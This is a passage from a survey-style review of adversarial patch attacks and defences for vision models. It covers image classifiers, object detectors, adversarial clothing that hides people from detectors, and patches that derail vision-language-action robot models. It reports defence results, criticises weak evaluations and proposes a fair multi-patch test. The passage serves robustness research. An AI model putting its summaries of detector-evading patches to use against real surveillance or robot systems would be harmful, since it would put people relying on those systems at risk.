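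Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but report no adaptive attack. They describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but their tables appear to give clean accuracy only without PatchBlock.

### Blurring what the model relies on most

*Concept-Based Masking* uses the attacked model's internal activations to choose which pixels to blur. For each class, it collects images that the classifier assigns to that class and breaks their activations down into "concepts", recurring patterns that each correspond to some visible feature. It then ranks the concepts by how much they affect the prediction. For a new image, it takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels that activate each one most. The predicted class of an attacked image is usually wrong, so the pixels that most support it should lie mostly on the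 patch.

These pixels can be anywhere, so the method could in principle blur several patches at once. This claim is untested, because the experiments varied the size of the patch but not the number of patches. On Imagenette images that had fooled the undefended classifier, the method restored the right answer for 94.4% at a patch size of 1%, 96.0% at 2% and 95.9% at 3%. PatchCleanser scored 92.2%, 91.2% and 90.3% at the same sizes.

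The comparison put PatchCleanser at a disadvantage by using three masks instead of the usual six. If "three masks" means three positions in each direction, each mask for a 32-pixel patch would be 96 pixels wide instead of 64 and would hide far more of the object.

The method's hidden limit is the share of pixels it blurs. When it blurred only 2% per concept, robust accuracy fell to 61.9% for the smallest patches and 52.1% for the largest. Blurring 10% raised robust accuracy to between 95.6% and 97.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 97.9% to 95.6%. Dividing a patch without changing its total area would not increase the number of pixels that need blurring. The limit of two concepts could be a bigger problem, since patches with different patterns might activate more than two. Using five concepts lowered clean accuracy to 91.2%. The paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

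### Training on many patches

Adversarial training adds no computing time once a model is in use, and the training images could contain patches of any number, size and position. But new patches are slow to make, and models trained this way usually resist only the attacks they were trained on, as *DiffPAD* (2024) points out.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, try to produce more varied training patches in less time. The usual method optimises one patch over a whole collection of images until the patch stops improving. Incremental patch generation optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 images for 200 rounds, saves the result, then continues from that patch with a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours for one. The new patches were slightly weaker, with an average success rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9%.

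Lee and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv5 on equal numbers of clean images and images with these patches. Attack success fell from 62.1% to 16.2% for the patches used in training, but it was 58.8% for new patches optimised on the trained model, so nearly all the protection disappeared.

Even the result for familiar patches may be too favourable. The trained model's mAP, on a measure that requires closely fitting boxes, was 75.5 on images with those patches but 46.8 on clean images, possibly because the patched test reused training images.

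When random noise replaced the optimised patches, the untrained model's failure rate was 52.5%, not far below the 62.1% with optimised patches. Much of the measured "attack success" therefore came from covering the objects, or from objects the model would have missed anyway. Training lowered the failure rate with noise to 17.8%, which suggests that the model learned to handle objects partly covered by noise much better than it learned to resist new attacks.

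Performance on clean images dropped slightly. mAP, computed the usual way, fell from 65.8 to 65.5, and the share of predicted boxes that were wrong rose from 25.6% to 29.1%.

Lee and colleagues varied the pattern and position of the patches but changed their size only a little, and they did not vary the number per image. Varying the number would multiply the layouts that training has to cover.

He et al. tested DorPatch on two CIFAR-10 classifiers that other groups had adversarially trained, neither of them on multi-patch attacks. WRN28-4 was trained on faint changes across the whole image, and ResNet110 on a single rectangle covering 12% of it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

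| Patch budget | WRN28-4, normal training | WRN28-4, adversarial training | ResNet110, normal training | ResNet110, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.8 | 70.7 | 11.9 | 64.7 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 57.3 | 2.3 | 29.6 |
| 6% | 0.7 | 31.4 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| 12% | 0.1 | 13.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both kinds of training helped a great deal against small budgets. At a 12% budget, however, ResNet110 was almost always wrong, even though its training patches had covered the same area. Training with one large rectangle evidently did not prepare it for scattered patches with the same total area.

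WRN28-4 did better at every budget. DorPatch's changes are faint and spread out, so they may have more in common with the changes in WRN28-4's training. The networks also differ in design, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. He et al. expect that training on DorPatch images would work better but take a lot of resources.

### Patches much larger than expected

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tests the opposite change, replacing the usual patch with a pattern that covers most of the body. The enlarged-patch test described earlier used FNC, a defence that limits the strength of features inside the model and does not depend on patch size. With usual-sized patches, AP for people was at least 53 with FNC and about 37 without it. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide and had 2.25 times the area, FNC no longer made a significant difference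 against an adaptive attack.

The researchers then made a shirt and trousers with a pattern optimised against three models at once: an undefended Faster R-CNN, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. When two people wore the clothes on camera, the attack succeeded in 96.1% of frames without a defence and in 64.8% to 98.4% with each of nine defences, which did not include PAD. With SAC and NAPGuard, the success rates were identical to those with no defence for all four sets of clothes in the study, so neither seems to have removed any part of the pattern that the attack needed.

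NAPGuard also struggled to locate patches on datasets with small objects. Together, the results suggest that a patch detector can fail when a patch is much larger or much smaller than those it was designed for. Other factors may also contribute, since clothing gives the attacker more pixels to optimise and stays visible from more directions, and enlarged patches defeated FNC only when the attacker accounted for that defence.

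How well adversarial training worked also depended on what the attacker knew. The adversarially trained model was fooled in only 5.5% of frames by clothes optimised against the undefended model, but in 76.6% when the clothes were optimised against the trained model.

### Robot-control models

The models under attack increasingly control movement as well as name objects. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's next movements. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that works inside such models. The defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates internal activity into individual features, to find a feature whose strength rises and falls with the presence of a patch. At each step, a simple classifier checks the model's internal state for an attack, and the defence weakens that feature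 only when the classifier detects one.

This defence does not require a patch's size or location, but Horiba and colleagues tested it with only one optimised patch for each model. The patch appeared in both camera views of SmolVLA, one of the two models, but they did not test several patches in one view. They did vary how often the patch appeared over time, showing it in three or ten short intervals per task.

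With ten intervals, the defence raised the task success rate from 26.0% to 32.4% on π0.5 and from 6.2% to 7.6% on SmolVLA. When the patch was always visible, the defence lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. With no attack, it did not affect π0.5 but lowered SmolVLA's success rate from 41.4% to 36.6%.

The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean frames in the main test on π0.5. In a separate test, it flagged every frame with a patch of random noise but few with a plain white or black patch. It may therefore respond more to noise-like texture than to anything specific to attacks.

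### What a fair multi-patch test needs

A fair test has to vary the number of patches and their total area separately, to show the effect of each. For example, it could use total areas of 1%, 2% and 4%, each divided into one, two, four and eight patches. The attacker should optimise each layout afresh, ideally several times, instead of shrinking copies of one patch. Plain grey patches in the same layouts would show how much of the damage comes from covering the object. Several patches on one object also need a separate test from one patch on each of several objects, the case Ma and colleagues tested.

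Some layouts should appear only in the final test. In Kumar and Agarwal's patch detection experiments with two networks, features from VGG16 gave the best results when the same patches appeared in training and testing, but those from a vision transformer did best on new patches. A test with only familiar patches would therefore have favoured the wrong network. The study varied the patches' patterns but not their layouts, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a new number of patches.

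Evaluations should test adaptive attacks across the same range of layouts because, as with SpaNN, resisting one adaptive patch does not show that a defence can resist several optimised together. The attacker should also try many relative weights for fooling the model and avoiding the defence, including very low ones.

Finally, the test needs to measure false alarms and accuracy on clean images with the defence running. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means about 1,080 false alarms an hour. At that rate, if one frame in 10,000 contains an attack and the defence catches 95% of attacks, it would raise about 105 false alarms for every attack it catches.

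The clean images should include harmless things that look like patches. In the clothing study, AP for people in simulated clothes with a random, non-adversarial pattern was 88.5 without a defence and 48.5 with SAC. A defence with no limit on the number of regions it removes can do this kind of damage in many parts of an image.
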